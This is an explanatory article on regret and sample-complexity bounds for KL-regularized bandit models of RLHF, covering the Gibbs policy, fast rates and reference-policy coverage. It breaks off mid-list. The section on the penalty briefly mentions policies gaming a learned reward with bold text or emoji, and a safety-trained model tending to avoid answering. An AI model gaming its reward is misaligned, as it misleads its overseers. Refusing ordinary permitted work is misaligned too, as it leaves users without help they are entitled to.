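# Regret bounds for language model training with a KL penalty, and what they assume about the reference policy

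## What is a KL-regularized bandit, and why is language model training described as one?

A KL-regularized bandit is a mathematical model of learning by trial and error. An algorithm repeatedly chooses an action, receives a numerical reward for that action alone, and incurs a penalty for departing from a fixed starting behaviour. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this departure. Since 2023, theorists have used this framework to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model according to people's judgements of its responses. The starting behaviour is that of the language model before this stage.

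### Prompts, responses and rewards

The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a gambler facing several slot machines that look identical but pay out differently. In the basic version, an algorithm has K actions and T rounds. Each action has its own reward distribution, which the algorithm doesn't know at the start. In each round the algorithm picks one action and observes only that action's reward. A news website that shows each visitor one headline and counts the clicks has this problem, because it doesn't learn whether the visitor would have clicked on a different headline. The algorithm therefore has to split its rounds between trying actions to learn about them and choosing whichever looks best so far.

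In a contextual bandit, the algorithm observes a context before each choice (for the website, perhaps the visitor's location), and the best action may depend on the context. The algorithm's goal is to find a good policy, a rule that gives a probability distribution over actions for each context.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, put RLHF into this form. The prompt x is the context. The action a is the whole response, which counts as a single choice even though it is a sequence of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). The language model is the policy π, and π(a|x) is the probability that it gives response a to prompt x. In each round a prompt arrives, the model samples a response, a person or a program judges it, and the algorithm updates the policy. The algorithm gets feedback only on what the model sampled,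 not on other responses it might have written.

In a contextual bandit, the algorithm's choice has no effect on which context comes next, and the monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives this as the key difference from reinforcement learning in general. The assumption fits single questions better than long conversations, where the user's next message depends on the last reply. The bandit model also ignores that a language model writes one token at a time. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) instead treats each token as an action and the prompt plus the tokens so far as the state. The two descriptions have the same penalized objective for a language model, because the penalties on single tokens add up to the penalty on the response. Treating whole responses as actions is enough for most of the results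 that follow.

### Regret and the standard rate

Let r(x, a) be the average reward for response a to prompt x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shortfall in each round is the average reward of the best available response minus the expected reward of the policy the algorithm used. The regret is the sum of these shortfalls over T rounds. If the regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

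Sample complexity is the number of rounds an algorithm needs before it can output a policy within ε of the best. An algorithm with regret √(KT) over T rounds falls short of the best policy by an average of √(K/T) per round, so a policy picked at random from those it used is within ε of the best, on average, once T reaches K/ε². If regret grew only as log T, about 1/ε rounds would be enough, up to a logarithmic factor, so halving the error would take roughly twice the data instead of four times as much.

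For K unrelated actions over T rounds, the best regret rate any algorithm can guarantee is √(KT). *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a short argument. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + √(K/T), and every other action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. Spreading T rounds over K actions allows T/K trials of each. An average estimated from n trials is accurate only to about 1/√n, which for n = T/K is √(K/T), the same size as the better action's advantage. The algorithm therefore can't reliably find the better action, and it loses √(K/T) in most of the T rounds, for a total of about √(KT). Known algorithms match this rate up to logarithmic factors.

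This is a worst-case rate. On any one fixed problem, the same standard algorithm has regret that grows only as log T. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* explains that each inferior action contributes log T divided by the gap between its reward and the best reward. Logarithmic regret is therefore not new in itself, but this bound grows without limit as the gap shrinks, and in the hard example above the gap shrinks as T grows.

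### 10^500 actions

For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token responses is K = 100,000^100 = 10^500. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret over T rounds can never exceed T, and √(KT) only drops below T after more than 10^500 rounds. Until then, the guarantee is no better than the trivial bound of T. Almost all of these responses are gibberish, but the basic bandit model has no way to include that knowledge, so it treats every response as an untried option.

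The number of responses, K, increases regret this much only because the algorithm sees just one reward per round. If every round revealed the rewards of all K responses, standard algorithms would have regret of order √(T log K), according to *Fundamental Limits of Online and Distributed Algorithms for Statistical Learning and Estimation* (2013). The natural logarithm of 10^500 is about 1,151, so, ignoring constants, reaching an average shortfall of 0.1 would take about 115,000 rounds instead of 10^502.

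Theorists avoid relying on the raw count by assuming that rewards follow a pattern across prompts and responses. They give the learner a reward class, a set of candidate reward functions from which it picks the one that best fits the data. For a neural reward model, the class would be all the functions the network can represent with different weights. N is the number of candidates or, when the class is infinite, the number of functions needed to approximate every member to within a small tolerance. For rewards that are linear in d features of the prompt and response, log N is roughly proportional to d.

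The bounds depend on log N rather than N. A wrong candidate can fit noisy data by luck, but the chance of this falls exponentially as evidence against it accumulates, so the evidence needed to rule out N wrong candidates at once grows only as log N. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives a precise version of this result for least-squares fitting. If we keep every candidate whose squared error on the data is close to that of the best fit, then with probability at least 1 − δ, each one has a total expected squared error over all past rounds of at most 32 log(N/δ). This limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so the average error per round has to fall. But the limit applies only to the kinds of responses the model has sampled. The error can still be large on responses it rarely samples, which is why coverage comes up so often in this literature.

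The argument requires realizability, the assumption that the true reward function belongs to the class. This is a strong assumption about human judgement, because if raters care about something that no function in the class can express, more data will not remove the resulting error. It is nonetheless standard. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) makes it for rewards, and Xie and colleagues make the corresponding assumption for policies, that the set of models under consideration contains the best one.

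A small reward class does not by itself remove the dependence on K. For general classes, the best possible rate is √(KT log N), where log N replaces the number of prompts. When rewards are linear in d features, d replaces K, because trying one response also gives information about others with similar features. Any useful guarantee for language models must rely on such structure or on something outside the reward class, such as a starting policy that already makes most of the 10^500 sequences extremely improbable.

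### Ratings and comparisons

The reward in a bandit is a number, but human feedback is often not numerical. Zhao and colleagues distinguish absolute ratings from preference comparisons. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer project, people scored responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For mathematics problems with known answers, a program can give 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Such scores fit the bandit model directly.

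For comparisons, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Theorists usually link the choice to an underlying reward through the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a₁ preferred to a₂) = exp(r(x, a₁)) / [exp(r(x, a₁)) + exp(r(x, a₂))]

The rater's choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the rater picks each response with probability 1/2. If they are 1 and 0, the rater picks the response with the higher reward about 73% of the time. The learner chooses the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable.

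Comparisons carry less information than ratings. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not affect comparisons between them, so comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the rewards. This does no harm, because the best policy under a KL penalty does not depend on that level. A wide range of rewards causes a worse problem. The better response wins more than 99.99% of the time when two rewards differ by 10, and almost as often when they differ by 8, so telling the two cases apart takes an enormous number of comparisons. Xie and colleagues note that every earlier guarantee in this setting grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and they regard this as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. With rewards between 0 and 1, the effect is only a constant factor.

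### The penalty

Developers add a KL penalty instead of only maximizing reward partly because the feedback covers a tiny fraction of possible responses, and a reward function fitted to it can be badly wrong elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues mention policies that fill their answers with bold text or emoji because these score highly under the learned reward. Even an accurate reward can be too narrow. Xiong and colleagues point out that a model trained only to maximize a safety reward tends to avoid answering, and that pure maximization leads to one fixed response per prompt, when users want variety. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason for the penalty, the "alignment tax", which is the loss of abilities that the model acquired earlier in training.

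The penalty charges the model for moving away from a reference policy π_ref. This is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which it learns to imitate example responses. For a given prompt x, the KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a|x) log [π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)]

To compute the KL divergence, we divide the probability of a response under the trained model by its probability under the reference, take the logarithm, and average over responses sampled from the trained model. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Both models compute the probability of a response as a product over its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens that is easy to calculate for any sampled response.

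The divergence is asymmetric. It is an average over the trained model's responses, so the penalty is large for producing responses that the reference would almost never give, and fairly small for dropping responses that the reference gives often. The penalty is infinite if the trained model assigns any probability to a response that has probability zero under the reference.

The regularized objective J combines reward and penalty, averaged over prompts:

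J(π) = expected reward of π − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number η is the inverse of the penalty strength, so a large η means a weak penalty. Practitioners mostly write β for 1/η. Xiong and colleagues use η for the penalty strength itself, so the value of 0.1 in their experiments corresponds to η = 10 here.

Regularized regret uses J in place of plain reward. It is the sum over rounds of J(π\*) − J(π_t), where π_t is the policy in round t and π\* is the policy with the highest J.

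### The Gibbs policy

The best policy under J has an explicit formula. Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Define

Z = Σₐ π_ref(a) exp(η r(a)) and π\*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(η r(a)) / Z

So π\* takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and divides by Z to make them sum to one. Physicists call a distribution of this shape a Gibbs distribution, hence the name Gibbs policy. To see that it maximizes J, take logarithms in the second definition and solve for the reward:

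r(a) = (1/η) log [π\*(a) / π_ref(a)] + (1/η) log Z

Now substitute this for r(a) in J(π). The terms with π_ref cancel, which leaves

J(π) = (1/η) log Z − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. The Gibbs policy is therefore the unique best policy, and its value is (1/η) log Z. Every other policy falls short of this value by exactly its KL divergence from the Gibbs policy, divided by η.

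To see what η does, suppose a model can answer a mathematics question in three ways and rarely gets both the answer and the working right.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Gibbs policy, η = 2 | Gibbs policy, η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.001 |
| Right answer, faulty working | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.033 |
| Right answer, sound working | 1 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.967 |

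For η = 2, the weights are 0.70, 0.25 × e ≈ 0.68 and 0.05 × e² ≈ 0.37, which sum to Z ≈ 1.75. Expected reward rises from 0.175 under the reference to about 0.41. The KL divergence is about 0.25 and the penalty is half of that, so J is about 0.28, which matches (1/2) log 1.75. The wrong answer is still the most common one. For η = 10, the expected reward is 0.98 and the wrong answer has almost no probability, but the KL divergence rises to about 2.8. Real training can go much further from the reference. Xiong and colleagues cite divergences above 25 in work at Anthropic.

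A policy that always gives the third response has a reward of 1, the highest possible, and a KL divergence from the reference of log 20 ≈ 3.0. With η = 2, its J is about −0.50, well below the 0.175 the model scores with no training. With η = 10, its J is about 0.700, just short of the optimum of 0.704. Whether a high J means a high reward therefore depends on η. For this reason, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that an algorithm with logarithmic regularized regret may still do poorly on ordinary regret.

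### The first guarantees

The early analyses of RLHF as a KL-regularized bandit did not show that the penalty makes learning easier, even though it rules out extreme policies and leaves a single smooth optimum. For rewards linear in d features, Xiong and colleagues proved that on the order of d²/ε² samples are enough to bring J within ε of its maximum. Xie and colleagues also proved a bound of order 1/ε², with a more general measure of difficulty in place of d². Both bounds have the same dependence on ε as those for bandits with no penalty.

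One earlier exception is *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), which gives a sample requirement that grows only as 1/ε for KL-regularized decision processes with either finitely many states and actions or a linear structure. The algorithm in that setting only has to identify a good policy at the end, so its losses during learning don't count.

The later bandit proofs already had the means to get a better bound. Xiong and colleagues bound the shortfall in J by an error term minus a multiple of the KL divergence between the best policy and the learned one. The subtracted term can only tighten the bound, but they don't use it when calculating how many samples are needed. In May 2024, Xie and colleagues remarked that tighter bounds should be possible when the penalty is strong, and later that year Zhao and colleagues proved one for bandits, requiring on the order of 1/ε samples.

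## Why does a KL penalty make regret grow more slowly?

Without a KL penalty, a learner that misjudges a reward can lose an amount proportional to its error. With the penalty, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error, provided that the error is small compared with 1/η. As the estimates improve, the losses therefore shrink much faster than the errors, so the regret, which is the sum of the losses over many rounds, stays small.

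### The shortfall is a divergence

As the derivation of the Gibbs policy showed, every policy π falls short of the best one by its KL divergence from π\*, divided by η:

J(π\*) − J(π) = (1/η) KL(π ‖ π\*)

In the mathematics example with η = 2, J is 0.175 for the untrained model, which is the reference policy, and about 0.28 for the Gibbs policy. The KL divergence of the reference policy from the Gibbs policy is about 0.21, and half of that equals the difference in J, 0.105.

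The divergence is smooth, zero at π\* and positive everywhere else, so J is rounded at its maximum. Near π\*, halving a policy's distance from it cuts the loss in J to about a quarter. Plain expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so halving the distance only halves the loss. For example, moving 2% of the probability from the best response to one that is worse by 0.2 loses 0.004, and moving 1% loses 0.002.

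### From errors to squared errors

A learner doesn't know the true reward r, so it fits an estimate r̂ and uses the Gibbs policy π̂ for that estimate. Let Δ(a) = r̂(a) − r(a) be the error for response a, again with one fixed prompt. To see how much the errors reduce J, we can add them gradually. For γ between 0 and 1, let π_γ be the Gibbs policy for the reward r + γΔ, so that π_0 is the best policy π\* and π_1 is the learner's policy π̂. Let G(γ) be the shortfall J(π\*) − J(π_γ), and let E_γ and Var_γ be the mean and variance over responses sampled from π_γ.

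Each π_γ is a reweighted version of π\*:

π_γ(a) = π\*(a) exp(γηΔ(a)) / M(γ), where M(γ) = Σₐ π\*(a) exp(γηΔ(a))

Putting this into the identity for the shortfall gives

G(γ) = γ E_γ[Δ] − (1/η) log M(γ)

Now differentiate with respect to γ. The derivative of (1/η) log M(γ) is E_γ[Δ], and the derivative of E_γ[Δ] is η Var_γ(Δ). So

G′(γ) = E_γ[Δ] + γη Var_γ(Δ) − E_γ[Δ] = γη Var_γ(Δ)

The two terms of first order in Δ cancel, and only the variance, which is of second order, remains. G(0) is zero, so by the mean value theorem the learner's shortfall G(1) equals γη Var_γ(Δ) for some γ between 0 and 1. Since γ is below 1 and a variance never exceeds the mean square,

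J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ η E_γ[Δ²]

This is the central lemma of the 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues, who derived it by differentiating with respect to the error of each response. (Their statement of the equality leaves out the factor γ, which is present in their proof, but the inequality holds either way.) The overall level of the rewards doesn't matter, because if r̂ is too high by the same amount for every response, the variance is zero and so is the loss.

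In a numerical example, two responses have equal true rewards, the reference policy is uniform, and η = 4. The best policy gives each response a probability of 0.5. If the learner overestimates one reward by 0.1, its policy gives that response a probability of about 0.599. The expected reward is unchanged, so the whole loss is the KL penalty, which is about 0.0196 / 4 ≈ 0.005. Halving the error to 0.05 reduces the loss to about 0.00124, a quarter as much. The lemma's upper bound for the larger error is between 0.020 and 0.024, about four times the actual loss. Replacing γ with 1 accounts for a factor of two, and replacing the variance with the mean square accounts for the rest.

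### Where the older proofs lost the fast rate

Earlier proofs started from a different decomposition. Let Ĵ be the objective with the estimated reward in place of the true one. Then

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = E_π̂[Δ] − E_π\*[Δ] + [Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂)]

The bracket is never positive because the learner chose π̂ to maximize Ĵ. Xiong and colleagues, among others, dropped it when they counted samples and bounded the remaining terms by the typical size of the error. With n samples, the mean squared error is of order 1/n, so the typical error is of order 1/√n, and getting within ε of the optimum takes on the order of 1/ε² samples.

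Zhao and colleagues (2025) attribute the looseness of the bound to dropping the bracket, which contains the KL terms. By the identity above, applied to the estimated reward, the bracket equals −(1/η) KL(π\* ‖ π̂). But the two-response case suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The average error in that case is 0.0599 under π̂ and 0.0500 under π\*, a difference of 0.0099, and the bracket is −0.0050, so dropping it only doubles the bound. The next step loosens the bound much more, because the proof adds the absolute values of the two averages instead of subtracting one from the other. This gives 0.11, more than twenty times the true regret of about 0.0049. Proofs that use an exploration bonus drop the average under π\*, which can only reduce the total, so their bound is 0.0599.

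The same holds in general. The difference between the two averages is η times the average of Var_γ(Δ) along the path from π\* to π̂, so it is second order in Δ. The penalty keeps the two policies close when the errors are small, so most of the error under one cancels against the error under the other. A proof has to preserve that cancellation to get the faster rate.

### Adding up the rounds

Suppose the typical error after t rounds is 1/√t. If each round's loss is proportional to the error, the total over T rounds is

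1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√T ≈ 2√T

If the loss is proportional to the squared error, the total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T ≈ log T

For T = 10⁶, the first sum is about 2,000 and the second about 14. The saving is similar for a learner that only has to output one good policy. To come within ε = 0.01 of the optimum with η = 4, it needs a squared error of about ε/η, which takes about η/ε = 400 samples. Under the older argument, it needs an error of about ε, which takes 10,000 samples. Both sample counts ignore constants and the complexity of the reward class.

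The learner's data are spread across K unrelated responses, so Ji and colleagues add up the squared errors one response at a time. After i trials of a response, the squared error of its estimate is about 1/i, so the errors over n trials add up to about log n. The total for all K responses is at most about K log T, and multiplying by η gives the regret bound. Their full bound has a second factor of log T, which they attribute mainly to requiring the estimates to be accurate in all T rounds at once.

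This sum counts the responses the learner sampled, whereas the lemma uses an average over the learner's policy. The differences between the two are zero on average, but the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, the standard tool for such sums, only limits their total to about √T. That is good enough for an ordinary bandit, where the regret is already about √T, but here it would be much larger than the logarithmic term. Ji and colleagues instead use an inequality that accounts for the variance of each term. Because the terms get smaller as the trials accumulate, the fluctuation is only about the square root of the sum itself.

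Squaring also reduces the regret caused by errors that more data can't remove. In *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) drop the realizability assumption and suppose only that some function in the reward class is within ζ of the true reward for every prompt and response. Their regret bound has an extra term of order ηTζ². With η = 4 and ζ = 0.01, this is about 0.0004 per round, up to a constant. But the term grows in proportion to T, so the bound is no longer logarithmic, and it gives no useful guarantee if every function in the class is off by 0.3 for some prompt and response.

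### Why the benefit fades as the penalty weakens

The bound η E_γ[Δ²] grows with η, and it is worse than the ordinary bound when η times the error is well above 1. This reflects a real change in the Gibbs policy, which at large η gives almost all of its probability to the response with the highest estimated reward. A small error can then switch it from one response to another.

Suppose the reference policy is again uniform and two responses have true rewards that differ by g. If the learner overestimates the worse one by 2g, it ranks them in the wrong order. By the identity, its loss is g × tanh(ηg/2). The hyperbolic tangent tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and close to 1 when x is large, so the loss is about ηg²/2 under a strong penalty and about g under a weak one. A learner with no penalty picks the worse response and loses exactly g.

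| η | Loss for an error of 0.1 | Loss for an error of 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0050 | 0.0012 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 3.3 |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 2.0 |

Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter at η = 4, but only to half at η = 400, where the losses are the same as with no penalty.

The same change occurs in the hard example behind the √(KT) rate, where one response is better than the rest by an undetectable margin Δ of order √(K/T). Ji and colleagues calculate the regret from missing this advantage when the reference policy is uniform. Under a strong penalty, it is of order ηΔ²/K per round, because even the best policy gives the better response a probability of only about 1/K. Over T rounds this adds up to about η, which doesn't grow with T. When ηΔ is larger than about log K, the regret per round is of order Δ again and the total returns to order √(KT). The η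 at which the rate changes therefore depends on both K and T.

Ji and colleagues also ran simulations with four responses and a million rounds, and recorded the highest regret over a range of reward gaps. With no penalty, this maximum grew as √T after about the first 100 rounds. With η between 5 and 500, its growth slowed over time, and slowed more for smaller η.

No algorithm can avoid the dependence on η. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues proved that some problems require at least on the order of min(η, 1/ε) · log N/ε samples. Their construction has many prompts with two responses each, one better than the other by c. If ηc is small, a wrong guess puts the learner about ηc² below the optimum, so getting within ε requires detecting differences of about √(ε/η). This takes on the order of η/ε trials per prompt. If ηc is large, a wrong guess puts the learner about c below the optimum, and it needs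 on the order of 1/ε² trials. The fast rate only begins once ε is below about 1/η, which is 0.1 for η = 10 and 0.001 for η = 1,000.

### An earlier fast rate

Before Zhao and colleagues, Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023) got a rate of 1/ε from regularization in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, for decision processes with S states, A actions and H steps. They rewarded the learner for the entropy (randomness) of its policy, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. In their setting, called pure exploration, the learner first collects data by practising how to reach every state, then computes a policy from the data. Only the final policy is evaluated, as in *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, so the result is not a regret bound.

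The algorithm of Tiapkin and colleagues needs on the order of H⁸S⁴Aη/ε episodes, up to logarithmic factors, while any algorithm for the unregularized problem needs at least about H³SA/ε². The first number is smaller only when ε is tiny: below about 10⁻⁸ with ten states, ten steps and η = 1. The result matters mainly because it showed that regularization can change the rate. Tiapkin and colleagues describe it as the first of its kind in reinforcement learning, although *Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2018) had already reported fast rates for bandits with a regularized objective.

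Tiapkin and colleagues also explain why the fast rate does not contradict the 1/ε² lower bound for plain reward. Regularization shifts a policy's value by order H/η, up to logarithmic factors. To get within ε of the highest plain reward, a learner must therefore set η to at least about H/ε. Substituting this into the fast rate η/ε gives H/ε², which again scales as 1/ε².

Their proof also relies on squared errors, but in each state it uses the largest squared error over all actions. A learner with few actions can try each one often enough to make even the largest error small, but this is impossible with 10^500 responses. The later lemma replaces the largest squared error with an average, so errors on responses that the policy almost never gives have little effect.

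### Which responses count in the average

The lemma averages over responses from π_γ, a policy between the best one and the learner's own. The learner can't sample from π_γ because it depends on the true reward. The learner's data come from some other policy, and least-squares fitting guarantees a small error only on the kinds of responses in the data.

The inequality can fail if the average is taken under the learner's own policy, though that policy would be convenient to use. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 1 and 0.5, the reference policy is uniform and η = 10. The learner estimates the second reward correctly but estimates the first as 0.2. Its policy then gives the better response a probability of only 0.047, so the average squared error under that policy is about 0.03. Multiplying by η gives 0.30, which is less than the true shortfall of 0.46. The underestimate adds little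 to the average because the learner rarely samples the response whose reward it underestimates.

A related problem is that data from the reference policy can contain few examples of the response that matters most. In the mathematics example with η = 10, that response is a right answer with sound working, which the reference policy gives 5% of the time and the Gibbs policy gives 97% of the time. A thousand samples would include about 50 such responses from the reference policy, compared with about 970 from the Gibbs policy. The squared error on this response is therefore about 19 times as large with data from the reference policy. If the reference policy gave a response with a probability of one in a million, a thousand samples would probably contain no examples of it.

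There are two main ways to connect the average to data that the learner can collect. One is to make every error smaller than 1/η before applying the lemma. The probabilities that policies on the path from π\* to π̂ give each response then differ by at most a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, so it makes little difference which policy supplies the data. The 2024 proof by Zhao and colleagues uses a version of this argument and requires a reference policy whose samples can be used to detect errors on every response the policy could give.

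The other way is to ensure that the learner never underestimates a reward, which an algorithm can do by adding a bonus for uncertainty. If Δ is never negative, a larger error means a larger squared error, so Δ and Δ² have a non-negative covariance. The derivative of E_γ[Δ²] with respect to γ is η times this covariance, so the average squared error is highest at γ = 1, which is the learner's own policy. Zhao and colleagues introduced this step in 2025, and the proof by Hong and colleagues gives a slightly better bound of η/2 times the average squared error under that policy. The learner samples from this policy in every round, so its new data come from the same distribution as the average in the bound.

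## What does it mean for the reference policy to cover good responses, and how much coverage is needed?

When the reference policy supplies all the data, the learner depends on how often that policy gives the responses the best policy would give, a property called coverage. Several coefficients measure coverage, and larger values mean worse coverage. Some compare the probabilities of a response under two policies. Others compare the errors a fitted reward function can make on different responses, which matters when data about one response also carry information about another.

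### Comparing probabilities

The strictest coefficient is the global density ratio, the largest value of π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) over all policies, prompts and responses. A policy can give the same response every time, so this ratio equals 1 divided by the smallest probability that the reference policy gives any response. In the mathematics example, the least likely response is a right answer with sound working, which has a reference probability of 0.05, so the global ratio is 20. With K possible responses, at least one has a reference probability of 1/K or less, so the ratio is at least K. For 100-token responses, K is 10^500, which makes any guarantee that depends on the ratio useless.

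*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) considers only the policies in a KL ball, meaning those whose KL divergence from the reference policy, averaged over prompts, is below some limit. It proves that coverage within the ball is enough for methods that sample new responses during training, but that direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model, needs global coverage.

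They also point out that the largest ratio within the ball can still be large. For a single prompt, a policy with a KL divergence of 1 can raise a one-in-a-million response to a probability of about 9.5%, a ratio of 95,000. Averaging over prompts weakens the restriction further. If a prompt makes up a thousandth of the distribution, a policy can always answer it with a one-in-a-million response and add only 0.014 to its average divergence.

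The single-policy coverage coefficient looks at the best policy alone:

C\* = the largest value of π\*(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) over prompts and responses

In the mathematics example, the Gibbs policy raises the probability of sound working from 0.05 to 0.21 at η = 2, so C\* is about 4.2. At η = 10, the probability rises to 0.967 and C\* to about 19.3. The best policy always lies in the KL ball of radius η, because moving away from the reference can gain at most 1 in reward, and a divergence above η would incur a penalty greater than 1. For any ball at least this large, C\* is therefore no greater than the ratio within the ball, which is no greater than the global ratio.

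### Why C\* is at most e^η

The Gibbs policy multiplies the reference probability of a response by exp(η r(a)) / Z, which limits C\* no matter how rare the good responses are or how many responses are possible. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the numerator is at most e^η and Z, the average of exp(η r) over reference responses, is at least 1. The ratio is therefore at most e^η, which is 7.4 for η = 2 and about 22,000 for η = 10.

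C\* is also at most 1/p, where p is the total reference probability of the responses with the highest reward, because Z is at least p times the numerator for those responses. Since p adds up the probabilities of all the best responses, a proof that a model could word in a million equally good ways can be well covered even if each wording is very rare.

The e^η limit can be misleading about a poor reference policy. Suppose good responses have a reward of 1 and a total probability of one in a million under the reference policy, and all other responses have a reward of 0.

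| η | C\* | Probability of a good response under the Gibbs policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.000007 |
| 10 | 21,600 | 0.022 |
| 20 | 998,000 | 0.998 |

At η = 2, C\* is small because the best policy under such a strong penalty also rarely gives good responses. The reference policy therefore covers that policy well without covering good responses. C\* approaches 1/p, which is a million here, only when the penalty is weak enough for the Gibbs policy to give good responses most of the time.

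The bound also holds when each token is a separate action, because the chosen token completely determines the next state. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) studies the case where an action's outcome is random, as a user's reply would be. A bad outcome can then cancel the benefit of one choice and leave just as much to gain from the next, so the ratios of successive choices keep multiplying and no fixed bound holds.

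Liu proves a weaker bound instead. Let h be η times the effective number of steps. An event with probability p under the best policy has probability at least e^(−2.75h) × p^(1+6h) under the reference policy. For h = 1/6, an event with probability 1% under the best policy has probability at least 0.006% under the reference policy.

These ratios all apply to data generated by the reference policy. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) lets a different policy collect the data and compares π\* with that policy instead. The e^η limit no longer applies, since the other policy may never give responses that the reference gives often.

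### Comparing errors

Ratios of probabilities ignore the reward class. If every candidate reward function that fits the data on common responses must also be right about a rare one, the learner doesn't need to see the rare one. The data coverage coefficient takes this into account. For a prompt x and a response a, let

D²(x, a) = the largest value, over pairs g and h in the reward class, of [g(x, a) − h(x, a)]² / E_ref[(g − h)²]

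where E_ref averages over prompts and reference responses. If D²(x, a) is 20, two candidates whose mean squared disagreement on reference data is 0.001 can have a squared disagreement of at most 0.02 on response a. The coefficient D² is the largest of these values over all prompts and responses. A weaker version, written D²_π\* here, is their average over responses from the best policy.

When responses are unrelated, the worst two functions for D²(x, a) differ only on the prompt-response pair (x, a). D²(x, a) is then 1 divided by the probability of that pair, which is the probability of the prompt times the reference probability of the response. D² is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest pair. In the mathematics example, which has a single prompt, D²(a) is 1.4 for a wrong answer, 4 for faulty working and 20 for sound working, so D² is 20.

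When rewards are linear in d features φ(x, a), the formula becomes

D²(x, a) = φ(x, a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(x, a), where Σ = E_ref[φφᵀ]

This quantity is large if response a's features point in a direction that reference responses rarely take. Its average over reference responses is exactly d, so its maximum is at least d. In their 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues note that, for any set of features, a result from experimental design theory gives a reference policy with a D² of order d. That policy spreads its responses to cover every direction. Supervised fine-tuning does not optimize for this coverage, and a model that nearly always writes in one style can have a D² far above d.

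The definition changes slightly when the data are comparisons between responses, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards. Zhao and colleagues subtract a constant for each prompt from the disagreement in the numerator and use a variance in the denominator.

### Which coefficients imply which

These are the values for the mathematics example, with the three responses treated as unrelated and a KL ball of radius 2η, the radius that Zhao and colleagues use.

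| Coefficient | η = 2 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Global density ratio | 20 | 20 |
| Density ratio within the KL ball | 20 | 20 |
| D² over all responses | 20 | 20 |
| D² averaged over the best policy | 6.4 | 19.5 |
| C\* | 4.2 | 19.3 |

The KL ball makes no difference here, because even a policy that always gives the rarest response has a divergence of only 3.0.

The global ratio is always at least as large as the ratio within the ball, which is at least as large as C\*. D² is always at least as large as its average over the best policy, and for a single prompt it never exceeds the global ratio. But a bound on either the ratio within the ball or D² does not imply a bound on the other, because the first restricts policies and the second restricts reward functions.

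*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows with two constructions that C\* and the averaged D² aren't comparable either. In a version of the first, responses have two features, accuracy and clarity, each worth up to half a point of reward. The reference policy gives an accurate but unclear response 49.95% of the time, a clear but inaccurate one 49.95% of the time, and an accurate and clear one 0.1% of the time. At η = 13.8, the Gibbs policy gives the accurate and clear response half the time, so C\* is 500. The averaged D² is only about 3, because the value of each feature can be learned from the two common responses.

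The second construction has many good responses with nothing in common. Suppose there are 100, each with a reference probability of 0.0001, and one weaker response with a probability of 0.99. If the penalty makes the Gibbs policy give good responses half the time, C\* is 50, but the averaged D² is about 5,000. The learner has to estimate 100 rewards separately, and each good response appears only about once in 10,000 samples.

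This is about as large as the difference can get. The best policy gives no response more than C\* times as often as the reference does, and the average of D²(x, a) over reference responses is d, so its average over the best policy is at most d × C\*. When responses are unrelated, there is one feature per prompt-response pair, so with S prompts and A responses to each, d = SA and the limit is SAC\*.

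### Learning from reference data alone

Zhao, Ji and colleagues asked how little coverage a learner needs when all n of its samples come from the reference policy. Their algorithm, KL-PCB (for "KL-regularized pessimistic contextual bandits"), has three steps:

1. Fit a reward function to the data by least squares.
2. Subtract from each estimated reward an amount proportional to D(x, a) × √(log N / n).
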